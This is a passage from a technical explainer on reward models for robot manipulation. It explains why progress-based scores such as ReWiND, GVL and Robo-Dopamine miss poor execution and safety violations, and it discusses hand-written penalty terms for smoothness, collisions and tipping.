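# Representing execution quality and safety constraints in reward models for robot manipulation

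## What a reward for robot manipulation has to judge

Robot manipulation is the use of robots, usually arms with grippers, to move objects in tasks such as picking things up, opening drawers, pouring, wiping and stacking. A reward model is a learned function that takes a recording of the robot's behavior and the task instruction and returns a score. Developers use the score to train robots, choose between possible actions and decide which recordings are worth learning from. Most current models score how far the task has advanced, so a robot can score high even if it finishes the task badly or breaks something on the way.

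### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A robot's policy is the program that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a paper on the shortage of bad behaviour in robot data, represents the policy as a function from an observation and an instruction to a probability distribution over short sequences of actions. The same scene can therefore lead to different movements on different tries. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, from start to end. For a tabletop arm, it typically consists of colour images from two cameras, one facing the scene and one on the robot's wrist.

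Many recent policies start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and answers in text. These policies, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and output arm movements. Many reward models also start from a VLM.

A policy can learn by imitation. People operate the robot, and training pushes the policy to reproduce what they did. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the number and quality of the demonstrations limit this method, and that the policy may act irrationally where demonstrations are missing or poor. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy acts, each step earns a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total goes up. That total, averaged over the situations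 the policy meets, is the expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, R is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, and γ is a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. Only R in this formula describes the task. If R is the same whether or not the arm knocks over a bowl, training gives the policy no reason to avoid the bowl. Robot developers often combine the two methods. They first train a policy to imitate many demonstrations, then improve it with reinforcement learning in a stage called post-training.

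A reward model supplies R. In the notation of Tian and colleagues it is a map

$$R_\theta(o_{1:T};\,c)\rightarrow r_{1:T}$$

in which the frames of the rollout, o, and the instruction, c, go in and one score per frame comes out; θ stands for the learned parameters. Other models return one score for a whole rollout. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey with a benchmark of its own, use a wider definition. The goal may be a picture or a demonstration instead of a sentence, the evidence may be a single image or a pair of rollouts, and the output may be a label, a probability or an ordering.

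The score has three main uses. In training, the algorithm searches for the policy whose rollouts score highest. To choose among candidate actions, the system draws several action sequences from an unchanged policy, predicts where each would lead, scores the predictions and executes the sequence with the highest score. To filter data, developers score recordings and train only on the better ones. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) did this with a score for geometric precision. In an exploratory test on a real robot, a policy trained on the top-scoring demonstrations succeeded more often than one trained on a random selection. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to check robot behaviour, adds a fourth use, evaluation, in which the score only measures a policy.

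Reinforcement learning needs better scores than choosing or filtering does. Liang and colleagues explain that choosing and filtering need only the right order among whole candidates, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy is optimised against the score and so is pushed towards cases where the score doesn't reflect the task. If one careless rollout scores too high, filtering adds one bad example to the data set, but reinforcement learning may train the policy to repeat that rollout every time.

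### One instruction, five rollouts

Suppose a robot is given the instruction "put the cup on the shelf", and a bowl stands near the path of its arm. Five rollouts follow.

- A: the robot places the cup cleanly on the shelf.
- B: the robot leaves the cup partly over the edge of the shelf.
- C: the robot knocks over the bowl on the way, then puts the cup on the shelf.
- D: the robot drops the cup from a height above the shelf, and the cup happens to land upright.
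- E: the robot moves carefully but stops before it has finished.

The last frames of A to D all show a cup on the shelf. A rule that checks only for a cup on the shelf passes all four and rejects E. Many simulated benchmarks use this kind of rule, called a goal predicate, which is a true-or-false test on the final state. Wan and colleagues note that a run can satisfy the predicate exactly and still fail the task.

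Inspecting the last frame more closely would help in some cases. The overhang in B is visible from a good angle, and the fallen bowl in C is visible if the camera covers that part of the table. But D can end in exactly the same state as A, and then no model can tell them apart without the earlier frames.

### Progress, quality and safety

Task progress is how far the task has advanced towards the state the instruction asks for. A signal at the end of the task shows only whether the robot finished. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a progress score can show whether the robot is getting closer, standing still or undoing what it did before. Progress is harder to estimate than success because a single image often does not determine it. If the job is to move several cups, the robot looks nearly the same when it picks up the first and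 when it picks up the second, although by the second it has already moved one cup. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat progress as a hidden state of the task that depends on its history.

Execution quality is how well the robot carries out the task, for example how firm the grasp is, how stable the placement is and how smooth the motion is. Genua and colleagues give the example of two robots putting a peg into a hole. One keeps the peg in line throughout and the other pushes the box out of position while aligning the peg, but both count equally towards a success rate. *RoboEval* (2025), a framework for testing manipulation policies, measures smoothness, contact stability and the timing of coordinated movements separately from progression and success. The separation also matters because a smooth motion can fail the task while a jerky one succeeds, as Wan and colleagues observe in their discussion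 of smoothness scores. E and D are roughly such a pair.

A progress curve can reveal stalls, setbacks and recoveries during an execution. But Genua and colleagues argue that progress measures describe how an execution advances towards the goal and leave out how the robot carries it out. The curve for D may have no dip.

A safety constraint is a condition that must hold throughout the task. Wan and colleagues give two examples: the arm must not touch a person standing beside the robot, and it must not push a cup off the edge of the table. If a robot must keep a bowl upright, knocking it over breaks the constraint even if the robot then sets it upright again.

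*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of household tasks built around this idea. Each task's safety rules are separate from its test for success, so a policy can succeed unsafely or fail safely. Some rules require a condition to hold at all times, and others forbid one event from happening before another. A program checks each simulated step against the rules, and a later good step cannot cancel a violation. Between 6% and 21% of the successful rollouts broke a rule, so C is not just a contrived case.

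Their results are also relevant to E. Policies not trained on the benchmark's own demonstrations looked safe in 78–83% of rollouts, but they broke a rule in 30–54% of the rollouts where they engaged with the objects at all. Much of their apparent safety came from doing nothing, so a safety figure is not very informative without a measure of progress.

Safety here concerns how a robot carries out a legitimate task. Peng and colleagues study failures in which a robot spills, tips or hits something while following an ordinary instruction in an ordinary scene, with no attacker involved. They distinguish this from research on malicious inputs and from tests of whether a system can recognise a hazard or write a safe-looking plan. Whether a robot should refuse a harmful instruction is another separate question, and a model could judge the five cup rollouts very well without helping to answer it.

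A shortcut is behaviour that looks like completion, or is scored as completion, without doing the task as intended. D is arguably a mild shortcut, since "put" normally means setting the cup down, which the robot didn't do. A clearer example would be a robot that holds the cup in front of the shelf, in line with the only camera, so that the image resembles a finished task.

People also judge rollouts by implicit criteria, which are standards that the instruction does not state. "Put the cup on the shelf" does not mention bowls, overhangs or the height of release, yet most people would mark down B, C and D. The same standard can be explicit in another task. For example, one instruction that Tian and colleagues used told the robot to put down a lid "without colliding with the bowl". The implicit criteria they name include stable places for objects and safe contact with the surroundings. Zhang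 and colleagues note that language tends to underspecify physical detail, and that human annotators can register things such as grasp stability and acceptable contact, which elapsed time or recorded object positions do not easily reveal.

These categories overlap, as B shows. While the cup stands, the overhang is a quality fault. If the cup falls a minute later, the task has failed, and if it falls on somebody's hand, the robot has also violated a safety constraint. The verdict can therefore depend on when the recording stops. Researchers also define the categories differently. Genua and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, list collisions and slips alongside smoothness as measures of execution. *RoboEval* puts safety and stability into one group of metrics, and Peng and colleagues count spills and tips as safety violations.

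Quality can be treated as a matter of degree, while a constraint is either kept or broken. Dropping the cup from two centimetres is better than dropping it from twenty. A limit on impact force would allow drops below some height in between and forbid those above it. This distinction doesn't settle how the faults compare with one another. C finishes the job and E does no damage, so people could reasonably disagree about which is worse, but a designer who wants a single number for each rollout has to decide.

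### From one reward per task to general reward models

For a long time, engineers wrote a separate reward for each task. Yu and colleagues cite a simulated walking robot whose reward combines terms for staying up and moving forward with a penalty for control effort. In manipulation, Liang and colleagues describe the usual reward as a distance to the target plus a condition for success, such as a bowl resting on a plate with the gripper open. The cup task would need the distance from cup to shelf and a bonus once the cup rests there. An engineer who had thought of the bowl could also add a penalty for moving it.

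This approach scales badly because every new task needs its own reward, and a VLA can attempt a great many tasks. A carelessly written reward can also lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the score in ways the engineer did not intend. A goal predicate also needs the positions of the objects. A simulator provides these exactly, but a real robot has to estimate them from its sensors, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the method is confined to simulation. Language models can now write the reward code, which saves labour, though Zhang and colleagues note that the code still depends on reliable access to quantities such as these positions. Some standards are hard to express in code, such as whether a robot tore part of a napkin while folding it, a case Tian and colleagues mention.

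General reward models take the instruction as an input, so one model can serve many tasks. Early versions used a network pretrained on images and text to measure how well the camera image matched a description of the goal. Newer ones, such as RoboReward, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine, learn from robot data across many tasks, including failed and partial attempts. With a general model, however, the engineer no longer has an obvious place to write down the penalty for the bowl. The model lowers the score for C only if its training data, pretraining or prompt gave it a basis for doing so.

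The outputs of these models also vary more than the shared name suggests. Liang and colleagues sort 114 methods into five families by what the raw output indicates.

| Family | Question | Example of an output |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | RoboReward gives a grade from 1 to 5 at the end of a rollout |
| Absolute Progress | How far along is it? | ProcVLM gives a value between 0 and 1 as the task proceeds |
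| Relative | Which is better? | Robo-Dopamine compares an earlier and a later state and returns a signed step between −1 and 1 |
| Temporal Value | What stage is this, and what time or return is still to come? | RynnValue predicts the seconds left until completion |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once | Robometer returns progress, success and a preference between two rollouts |

A score of 0.8 can mean that the task is done with probability 0.8, or that the robot has completed four fifths of it. If the score is a preference utility (a number that a model learns from comparisons), it has meaning only relative to the scores of similar items. If the score is an expected return, it also depends on the policy that will continue from the current state. When a cup falls off the shelf, the robot loses progress, but the expected return may stay high if the policy usually manages to pick the cup up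 again.

None of the five questions directly covers how carefully the robot worked or whether it broke a constraint. Wan and colleagues, who classify scores by what they represent, list safety and execution quality in separate rows, alongside success, progress and human preference. In the scheme of Liang and colleagues, the two can enter through the criterion behind a comparison, the wording of a grade, or an extra output of a Hybrid model. Flora-Rewarder, a Hybrid model, outputs both a grade for the episode and a judgement of each step's action quality. A model's family alone therefore does not determine how it treats the bowl. Two Relative models may rank A and C differently if one learned from people who objected to the fallen bowl and the other from the order of frames in successful demonstrations.

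## Why scores of task progress miss bad execution

Most progress models are trained on labels that give each frame's position in a recording of a successful attempt, rather than on human judgments of the robot's work. This saves a great deal of annotation, but the labels contain no information about how carefully the robot worked.

### Elapsed time as a label

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna et al., 2024) defines progress as a number that starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the frame satisfies the goal. In an expert recording with T frames, frame t has progress t/T, so nobody has to look at the frames to label them. If a demonstration of the cup task lasts ten seconds, the frame at eight seconds gets 0.8.

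The rule assumes that the demonstrator succeeds and gets steadily closer to the goal. If the demonstrator pauses for two of the ten seconds, the label still rises by 0.2. If the demonstrator knocks over the bowl at five seconds and carries on, the labels are the same as for a clean demonstration of the same length.

A model that trains only on successful recordings may also give high scores to failures, because it has never met one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, dealt with this by making artificial negative examples from the successful recordings. Their loss (the error that training reduces) has one part for ordinary and mismatched videos:

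$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R_\theta(o_{1:t},c)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_\theta(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},c)^2$$

R is the model's score after the first t frames, c is the instruction, and o^other is a video of an unrelated task. Training pushes the score towards t/T when the video matches the instruction and towards zero when it doesn't.

The other part of the loss uses rewound videos. The program picks a random frame i, cuts the recording there and appends the preceding k frames in reverse order:

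$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rewind}}=\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R_\theta(o_{1:t},c)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R_\theta([o_{1:i},o_{i-1:i-t}],c)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2$$

If a recording has 100 frames and the program cuts it at frame 60 and rewinds 20 frames, the labels climb to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. A clip of a robot grasping a cup looks like a robot letting go of it when played in reverse, so the model learns to lower its score when a robot lets go of the cup. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. Tian and colleagues give a shorter version in which every synthetic negative has a target of zero, but in the original only the mismatched videos have that target.

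These negatives take very little effort to make. Zhang, Luo and colleagues needed only about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own workspace. They added about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data from many laboratories.

The training data has no clip in which the score drops because the bowl falls, so the model gets no label for a case like rollout C, in which the robot knocks over the bowl halfway through and then puts the cup on the shelf. The bowl stays upright both in a clean demonstration, where the labels rise, and in its rewound version, where the arm moves backwards and the labels fall. A video paired with the wrong instruction is labeled zero whatever happens to the bowl.

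A careless demonstration in the training data would make things worse, because the labels would keep rising while the bowl fell. If the program rewound that clip, the labels would decrease as the bowl returned upright. Zhang, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rewinding can produce physically implausible sequences, but they expect no harm because such sequences don't occur when a robot is running.

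Even with the label missing, C's score might drop by accident, because a frame with a fallen bowl is unlike the training data and a neural network's output on unfamiliar input is hard to predict. But the rest of the frame, with the cup in the gripper and the arm halfway to the shelf, resembles training frames with labels near 0.5, and training has fitted the score to those features.

### A completion percentage from a VLM

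Ma and colleagues' Generative Value Learning (GVL) needs no training on robot data. It takes 30 frames from a recording, keeps the first as a reference for the starting scene and shuffles the others. A VLM then estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. It makes these estimates in sequence, with its earlier answers in the input, which helps keep them consistent. Users can also add example videos with known t/T values.

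The frames are shuffled because VLMs tended to return steadily rising scores when given the frames in order, whatever the video contained. The first frame stays unshuffled because many manipulation videos are equally plausible backwards, and without it the VLM could not tell which end came first.

A VLM's pretraining data presumably includes many spills and breakages, so GVL can draw on knowledge of bad outcomes that t/T labels lack. However, GVL prompts the VLM to estimate task completion. If the cup is close to the shelf and the bowl is lying on its side, "80% complete" may be a correct answer.

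Frame sampling also hides some faults. Thirty frames from a 30-second recording are about a second apart, so a brief collision can start and finish between two frames. In rollout D, the robot drops the cup from above the shelf and it lands upright. One frame may show the cup above the shelf and the next may show it standing on the shelf, but a gentle placement can produce the same two images.

Progress estimates detect some kinds of poor execution. Ma and colleagues point out that low-quality recordings often contain repeated attempts, whose frames look alike, so the estimated progress stops rising steadily. The progress curve would therefore show that a robot fumbled a grasp three times, but it might not show that the robot knocked over a bowl without slowing down.

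### Signed steps between two images

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two moments of a rollout and estimates the progress or regress between them. Its labels come from expert recordings in which people have marked keyframes that separate the sub-tasks. A program samples the same number of states within each sub-task and numbers all the states from 0 to M, so state i has progress Φ = i/M. A slow grasp and a quick lift therefore count equally, whereas measuring progress by elapsed time, t/T, would give more weight to the grasp.

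The model receives a "before" state p and an "after" state q, each from up to three cameras, along with pictures of the task at its start and at its end. Its target is a signed step that Tan and colleagues call a hop:

$$\mathcal{H}(p,q)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{1-\Phi(p)} & \text{if } q\ge p\\[2ex]\dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{\Phi(p)} & \text{if } q<p\end{cases}$$

A move from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half of the remaining distance, so the hop is +0.5. A move from 0.7 back to 0.4 loses 0.3 of the 0.7 gained, so the hop is about −0.43. With this scaling, a chain of predicted hops always gives a total between 0 and 1. Errors can still build up along the chain, so Tan and colleagues average the chained total with two direct estimates, one measured from the start and one from the goal.

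The training set has 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people. As with ReWiND, the labels come from the position of frames in successful recordings. A positive hop pairs an earlier state with a later one from the same recording, and a negative hop reverses the pair. "Regress" therefore means a return to something like an earlier stage of a successful attempt. A fallen bowl doesn't look like an earlier stage, because the bowl was standing in all of them.

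Robo-Dopamine does respond to setbacks in reaching the goal. In one test, a person moved the target board while the robot was inserting a block. The robot missed, and the estimated progress dropped sharply, then rose again when the robot realigned the block. In another test, the three-camera version sorted 180 real rollouts into successful, partly successful and failed with 92.8% accuracy. Both tests concern whether the objects ended up where they should, which is also what the labels describe.

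Tan and colleagues note that the still images they compare don't show inertia and can leave it unclear whether a gripper is grasping or releasing an object. They plan to use continuous video and add touch and sound. Better inputs would make the drop in D easier to detect, but the model would still need a label that counts the drop as a fault.

### When two transitions have equal progress

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, express the problem as a short proposition. Take two transitions that start from the same history with the same goal. One of them follows successful execution and the other fails, but they end in states with the same progress:

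$$p(z^{\text{succ}})=p(z^{\text{fail}})$$

Here z is the network's encoding of the final image and p is its progress value. If the reward is a function f of progress alone, it must be the same in both cases, so rescaling or thresholding the progress cannot help. Rewarding the change in progress doesn't help either, since both transitions started from the same place.

In the cup task, the two transitions could be half a second of A and the half second of C in which the bowl tips over. The cup moves the same distance towards the shelf in both. If the model assigns a score of 0.5 at the end of each, tipping the bowl over has no effect on the reward.

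Zhang, Zeng and colleagues propose to score the transition instead of the state. Their model, which trains only on successful recordings, predicts how the encoded image should change over the next half second. The core of the reward compares this predicted change v with the actual change u:

$$r(u,v)=\cos(u,v)\cdot\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\tau}\Big|\log\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\Big|\Big)$$

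The cosine is highest when the two changes point in the same direction, and the exponential factor is highest when they have the same size. The constant τ sets how quickly a mismatch in size lowers the reward. If the successful transition has the higher cosine and the exponential factors are equal, it gets strictly more reward.

The proof relies heavily on its assumptions. One is that the model estimates equal progress for careful and careless attempts, which a real model might not do. ReWiND scores the whole history of frames, and Robo-Dopamine compares pairs of states, so either could in principle give a lower value when the bowl falls. The argument would not apply in that case. Elapsed-time labels make equal estimates more likely because they are the same for careful and careless attempts at the same point in the task, but the proposition doesn't establish how often equal estimates occur.

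The favourable half of the proposition also holds only if the failed transition points further away from the predicted one. A small bowl at the edge of the image might hardly change the direction. A careful detour around the bowl might change it a lot if the demonstrators usually went straight. The reward measures similarity to what successful demonstrators did, which overlaps with quality and safety but is not identical to them. It also recovers once the robot's movements match the prediction again. This is useful when the robot has corrected a mistake, but in C the later movements could score well while the bowl is still lying on its side.

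Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also tested how well different rewards separate success from failure, using 400 real-robot recordings. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen successful recording has a higher average reward than a randomly chosen failed one. It was 0.95 for Dream2Reward, 0.93 for Robometer and 0.41 for Robo-Dopamine, where random scoring would give 0.5. Robometer predicts progress too, alongside success and preferences, so a model that learns progress can still tell success from failure quite well. However, 200 of the 234 successful recordings were human demonstrations, while every failed one came from a policy. A score that only separated people from policies would also have done well, so the test may overstate how well Dream2Reward and Robometer recognize success.

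Another of their comparisons relates more closely to execution quality, using rollouts from 40 other tasks rated from 1 to 5 for quality. In rollouts rated 1 or 2, Dream2Reward scored below its neutral level for the task on 74.5% of steps, compared with 41.3% for Robometer and 6.1% for Robo-Dopamine. The ratings apply to whole rollouts, so it is unclear whether the low scores fell on the moments that people objected to. Dream2Reward's developers also ran these tests themselves.

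### Agreement with human evaluators

Tian and colleagues compared progress-based reward models with human judgement on a larger and more varied set of rollouts from *RoboArena* (2025), a project in which evaluators at several sites test general-purpose robot policies. An evaluator chooses a task and writes the instruction. Several policies then attempt it on the same robot from similar starting positions, without the evaluator knowing which policy is which. The evaluator scores each rollout from 0 (failure) to 100 (success). For a representative pair, the evaluator also states which rollout was better and why.

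The comparison covered 723 tasks with two to six rollouts each. Tian and colleagues sorted the tasks into seven categories of increasing complexity: picking and placing (427 tasks), pushing and pulling (32), opening and closing (72), stacking (47), reorienting objects (68), pouring (30) and using tools (47).

The test covered ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine. ReWiND was trained on Open X-Embodiment for the test, and GVL ran with GPT-5 instead of the original Gemini model. Robo-Dopamine was the released 8-billion-parameter version, with no adaptation to the tasks. It also requires an image of the goal, so it was given the last frame of a successful rollout, and that rollout was excluded from the test.

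For each rollout i, they added up the model's rewards over all steps to get a total ŷ. They then checked whether these totals put the rollouts in the same order as the human scores y. For a task c, let P_c be the set of all pairs of rollouts with different human scores. The disagreement D_c is the share of these pairs that the model puts in the wrong order, and the accuracy A combines all tasks:

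$$D_c=\frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_c}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(y^i-y^j)\neq\operatorname{sign}(\hat y^i-\hat y^j)\big]$$

$$A=1-\frac{\sum_c |P_c|\,D_c}{\sum_c |P_c|}$$

Suppose an evaluator scores three rollouts 90, 60 and 20, which gives three pairs to compare. If the model misorders only the top two, D_c is 1/3 and the accuracy on this task is 2/3. Tasks with more pairs count for more in A, and random guessing gives 0.5.

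The three models' accuracy was 0.72 to 0.77 on picking and placing, in the low to mid 0.6s on reorienting and pouring, and 0.52 to 0.62 on tool use. The lowest tool-use result is barely better than chance. By contrast, Tan and colleagues report a value-order correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 for the three-camera version of the same Robo-Dopamine model on DROID, a set of robot demonstrations, but that test only measures whether scores rise in recording order.

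In one video that Tian and colleagues recorded on their own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot lifted the lid and moved it towards the table, but knocked it into the bowl. All three models gave high rewards, which kept rising during the collision. The models therefore failed to penalize the violation of an explicit instruction.

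In the other video, a robot had to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate, and some of the nuts landed beside it. GVL and ReWiND kept raising their scores during the spill. The spill is partly a failure to complete the task, because some nuts did not end up on the plate. The models seem to have tracked the pouring motion more closely than its result.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the models give too much weight to signs of progress that were only correlated with success in the training data. They attribute this mainly to a shortage of recordings of bad behaviour. The way progress models get their labels suggests that someone would also have to score those recordings. If developers added videos of falling bowls and labelled them with t/T, the model would learn that falling bowls are normal. Tian and colleagues improved GVL's agreement with people by adding failure videos, and on difficult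 tasks the gains were largest when the videos came with lowered scores.

They also consider the objection that the real problem is missing sensors, since cameras do not measure force or touch. They reply that people judge these behaviours accurately without such signals. This is convincing for a lid that visibly hits a bowl, but less so for a grip that is slightly too tight, which a human evaluator might also miss.

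The accuracy figures are weaker evidence about quality and safety than they might seem from the videos. RoboArena calls the evaluators' numbers "progress scores", and intermediate values stand for partial success. In their written reasons, evaluators mention stable grasps, good placement and safety-relevant contact, so they did pay attention to execution. But with only one number per rollout, we can't tell how much of a difference in scores came from execution and how much from how far the robot got. A model could do badly on tool use just because it is harder to see how much of a whiteboard the robot has wiped. A more direct test would compare only rollouts that finish the task, such as A and C.

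The scoring method may itself have caused some of the disagreement. When a model returns a progress value for each frame, the sum grows with the length of the recording, so a robot that gets stuck near the goal for a long time can get a higher total than one that finishes quickly. The measure also treats every reversed pair alike, so reversing scores of 51 and 50 counts the same as reversing 100 and 0. The most difficult categories are also small, with 30 pouring tasks and 47 tool-use tasks.

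The study also covers only three models, all of which estimate progress in some form. It leaves out Robometer and RoboReward, which also learn from failed or partial attempts. It has no comparison model of similar size that learned from judgements of quality, so it cannot separate the effect of progress labels from that of weak visual understanding. It also tested Robo-Dopamine without adaptation, whereas Tan and colleagues recommend adapting it with one demonstration of a new task.

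### Safety criteria inside a progress score

Robo-Dopamine receives a text prompt with each pair of images. Under completeness and accuracy, the prompt's evaluation criteria include correct contact, grasp quality, stability and the absence of collisions. The prompt also instructs the model to let a bad grasp, a collision or an unstable pose in any camera view override its judgement of progress. As written, the prompt covers most of what is wrong with B, C and D.

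The criteria guide the model's answer, but the training labels come from the positions of the two states in an expert recording. The same wording accompanies examples with high and low labels, so it does not help the model predict the label. If an expert bumped into a bowl and carried on, the score should be lower under the criteria, but the label would still be positive, and Tan and colleagues trained the model to match the label.

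The wording of the criteria could still have some effect, because Robo-Dopamine starts from a pretrained VLM that may have kept some ability to apply a written rule. One could check this by deleting the lines about collisions and seeing whether the scores change. Tan and colleagues' ablations, which remove one component at a time, cover the averaging of progress estimates, the form of the reward and the adaptation to a new task, but not the criteria.

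GVL provides more direct evidence, because Tian and colleagues put safety into its prompt as well. The prompt calls the VLM a safety-aware evaluator, tells it to consider unsafe behaviour and the user's preferences, and allows a reward of 0 for a clear safety violation. GVL still gave rising rewards when the lid hit the bowl. The prompt also required the VLM to judge each frame independently and in random order, which makes it harder to recognise a collision from the movement that caused it.

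Even if a model followed the criteria perfectly, its output would not separate them. Robo-Dopamine returns a single percentage, and a result of −20% could mean that the cup slipped back, the arm hit the bowl, or a small advance came with a serious collision. Someone who wants to forbid collisions but tolerate slow progress cannot recover separate judgements of collisions and progress from that number, or weight them differently afterwards.

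A drop in the score may also disappear when Tan and colleagues turn progress into a reward for reinforcement learning. Their reward for a step is

$$r_t=r_{\text{gold}}+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where r_gold is 1 if estimated progress has reached at least 0.95 and 0 otherwise. When one adds up the discounted rewards of a rollout, the progress value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Tan and colleagues chose this form deliberately, so that progress guides learning without changing which policy is best.

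The cancellation also removes temporary penalties. If the model lowers its progress estimate when the bowl falls, then raises it again as the cup approaches the shelf, the loss and the later gain cancel in the total. The collision reduces the return only if it delays completion or keeps the estimate below 0.95 at the end. If rollouts A and C start from the same scene and reach that threshold at the same moment, they earn the same return.

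## Giving quality and safety their own terms and outputs

A collision no longer cancels out if it has its own term in the reward. If the reward subtracts a fixed amount when the bowl falls and nothing later adds it back, C earns less than A even if both robots deliver the cup at the same moment. An engineer can write this term as code, or a learned model can return a safety score alongside its progress score. Either way, someone has to decide how much a fallen bowl counts against a delivered cup.

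### Penalties written by hand

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm on tasks such as inserting a peg, screwing a leg into a table and putting a drawer into a cabinet. They used the same reward for every task. Three of its terms concern the task: at each step the robot earns 1 if the object is within tolerance of its goal, up to 0.1 for bringing the object close to the goal, and up to 0.1 for keeping the gripper close to the object. Two further terms concern how the robot moves:

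$$r_{\text{smooth}}=-10^{-4}\lVert a_t\rVert^2-10^{-3}\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2-10^{-2}\lVert \dot q_t\rVert^2$$

$$r_{\text{term}}=-100\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{abnormal state}]$$

Here a is the action (a small change in the gripper's position and angle) and q̇ is the joint velocity. The smoothness term penalises large actions, abrupt changes in action and fast joint motion. The other term subtracts 100 if the robot reaches an unsafe or physically invalid state, which also ends the attempt.

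The penalties on motion are small. One joint turning at one radian per second incurs a penalty of 0.01 per step, so 100 such steps cancel the reward for one step with the object in place. Because the formula squares the speed, moving twice as fast quadruples the penalty per step. The movement then takes half as many steps, so its total penalty doubles.

Yin and colleagues found that performance was largely insensitive to moderate changes in the weights. They credit the wide range of starting states in training for most of the learning. Their simulation results are success rates, though, and with a smaller penalty on joint speed, the arm might move more roughly and still get the peg into the hole just as often. Their main ablations vary the number of parallel simulations and the range of grasps, so they don't show how the penalty weights affect the motion.

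Some of their other results suggest that a policy could succeed at a task while executing it poorly. On a real robot, the peg policy succeeded in 85% of attempts, but in only 22% with a single grasp, without dropping the peg and picking it up again. In simulation, the drawer policy never learned a stable grasp. It flipped the drawer repeatedly and then pushed it into the cabinet, which a person might not accept from a robot handling their furniture. To make the real robot move more gently, Yin and colleagues gradually reduced how far each action could move the gripper, especially up and down, so that it would not press too hard. The smoothness penalties were apparently not enough to keep contact forces low.

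The smoothness penalties wouldn't protect the bowl, because they measure only the robot's motion. A slow arm can tip the bowl over with almost no penalty. Penalizing this requires measurements of the bowl, as in *Learning Failure Prevention Skills for Safe Robot Manipulation* (2023), where a robot stirs the contents of a bowl with a spoon. One risk model uses the distance the bowl has slid from its starting position, another uses its angle of rotation, and a third uses the volume of material spilled. Each risk switches on when its measurement passes one threshold and off when it falls to another. On a real robot, cameras could give a rough angle as long as the arm didn't block the view, but the spilled volume would be much harder to estimate.

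### Rushing, throwing and tipping

Badly written terms can cause new faults. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri et al., 2026) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to lift a model of a person from a bed into a wheelchair, then replayed the movements on a physical robot with a mannequin. Some replays failed, but others completed the transfer without help.

The physical robot makes an emergency stop if its zero-moment point leaves a 12 by 12 centimetre square. The zero-moment point is the point on the floor where the ground's push balances the robot's weight and acceleration, and a robot starts to tip when this point moves outside its area of support. Miller and colleagues copied the rule into the simulation. If the point left the square, the attempt ended and the reward fell by 1,000. They also gave the policy the point's position as an input, so that it could learn which movements brought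 the point close to the edge.

Their first reward for precise placement went wrong. At every step it paid for how close the person's body was to its place in the wheelchair. They measured closeness as

$$u_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(1-\tanh\frac{d_j(t)}{k}\Big)$$

where d is the distance of each of N points on the body from its goal and k sets how quickly the value drops with distance. The policy learned to rush to the wheelchair, because an early arrival gave it more steps on which to collect the reward, and its placement became less precise.

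An attempt lasts 300 steps when the wheelchair is nearby. Suppose a hasty robot reaches a closeness of 0.7 at step 100, a careful one reaches 0.95 at step 200, and each stays there until the end. From then on, the hasty robot collects a total reward of 200 × 0.7 = 140 and the careful one 100 × 0.95 = 95.

Miller and colleagues changed the reward to the improvement in closeness since the previous step. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate values then cancel, as in Robo-Dopamine's reward:

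$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(u_t-u_{t-1})=u_T-u_0$$

If both robots start from a closeness near 0, the hasty one now earns 0.7 and the careful one 0.95.

This sum leaves out the discount factor γ, which was 0.99 in their training. With discounting, the total becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(u_t-u_{t-1})=\gamma^{T-1}u_T-u_0+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}u_t$$

The last part is the old reward multiplied by 0.01. This keeps some incentive to arrive early but makes it much weaker relative to the other terms, which include a bonus for getting every point on the body to its goal.

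The cancellation helps here because precise placement depends only on the final position. In a term for the bowl, it would hide a temporary fall, as it does with progress scores.

Another problem was the reward for moving the person towards the wheelchair, which did not depend on how the robot moved them. Miller and colleagues ran a simpler baseline five times on a version with a distant wheelchair. One policy carried the person upside down by the ankles, two threw them into the air, and one flipped them through 360 degrees. Only one completed the transfer. The full method multiplies the reward for transport by a gate:

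$$\sigma=\frac{1}{1+e^{(d-d_0)/k}}$$

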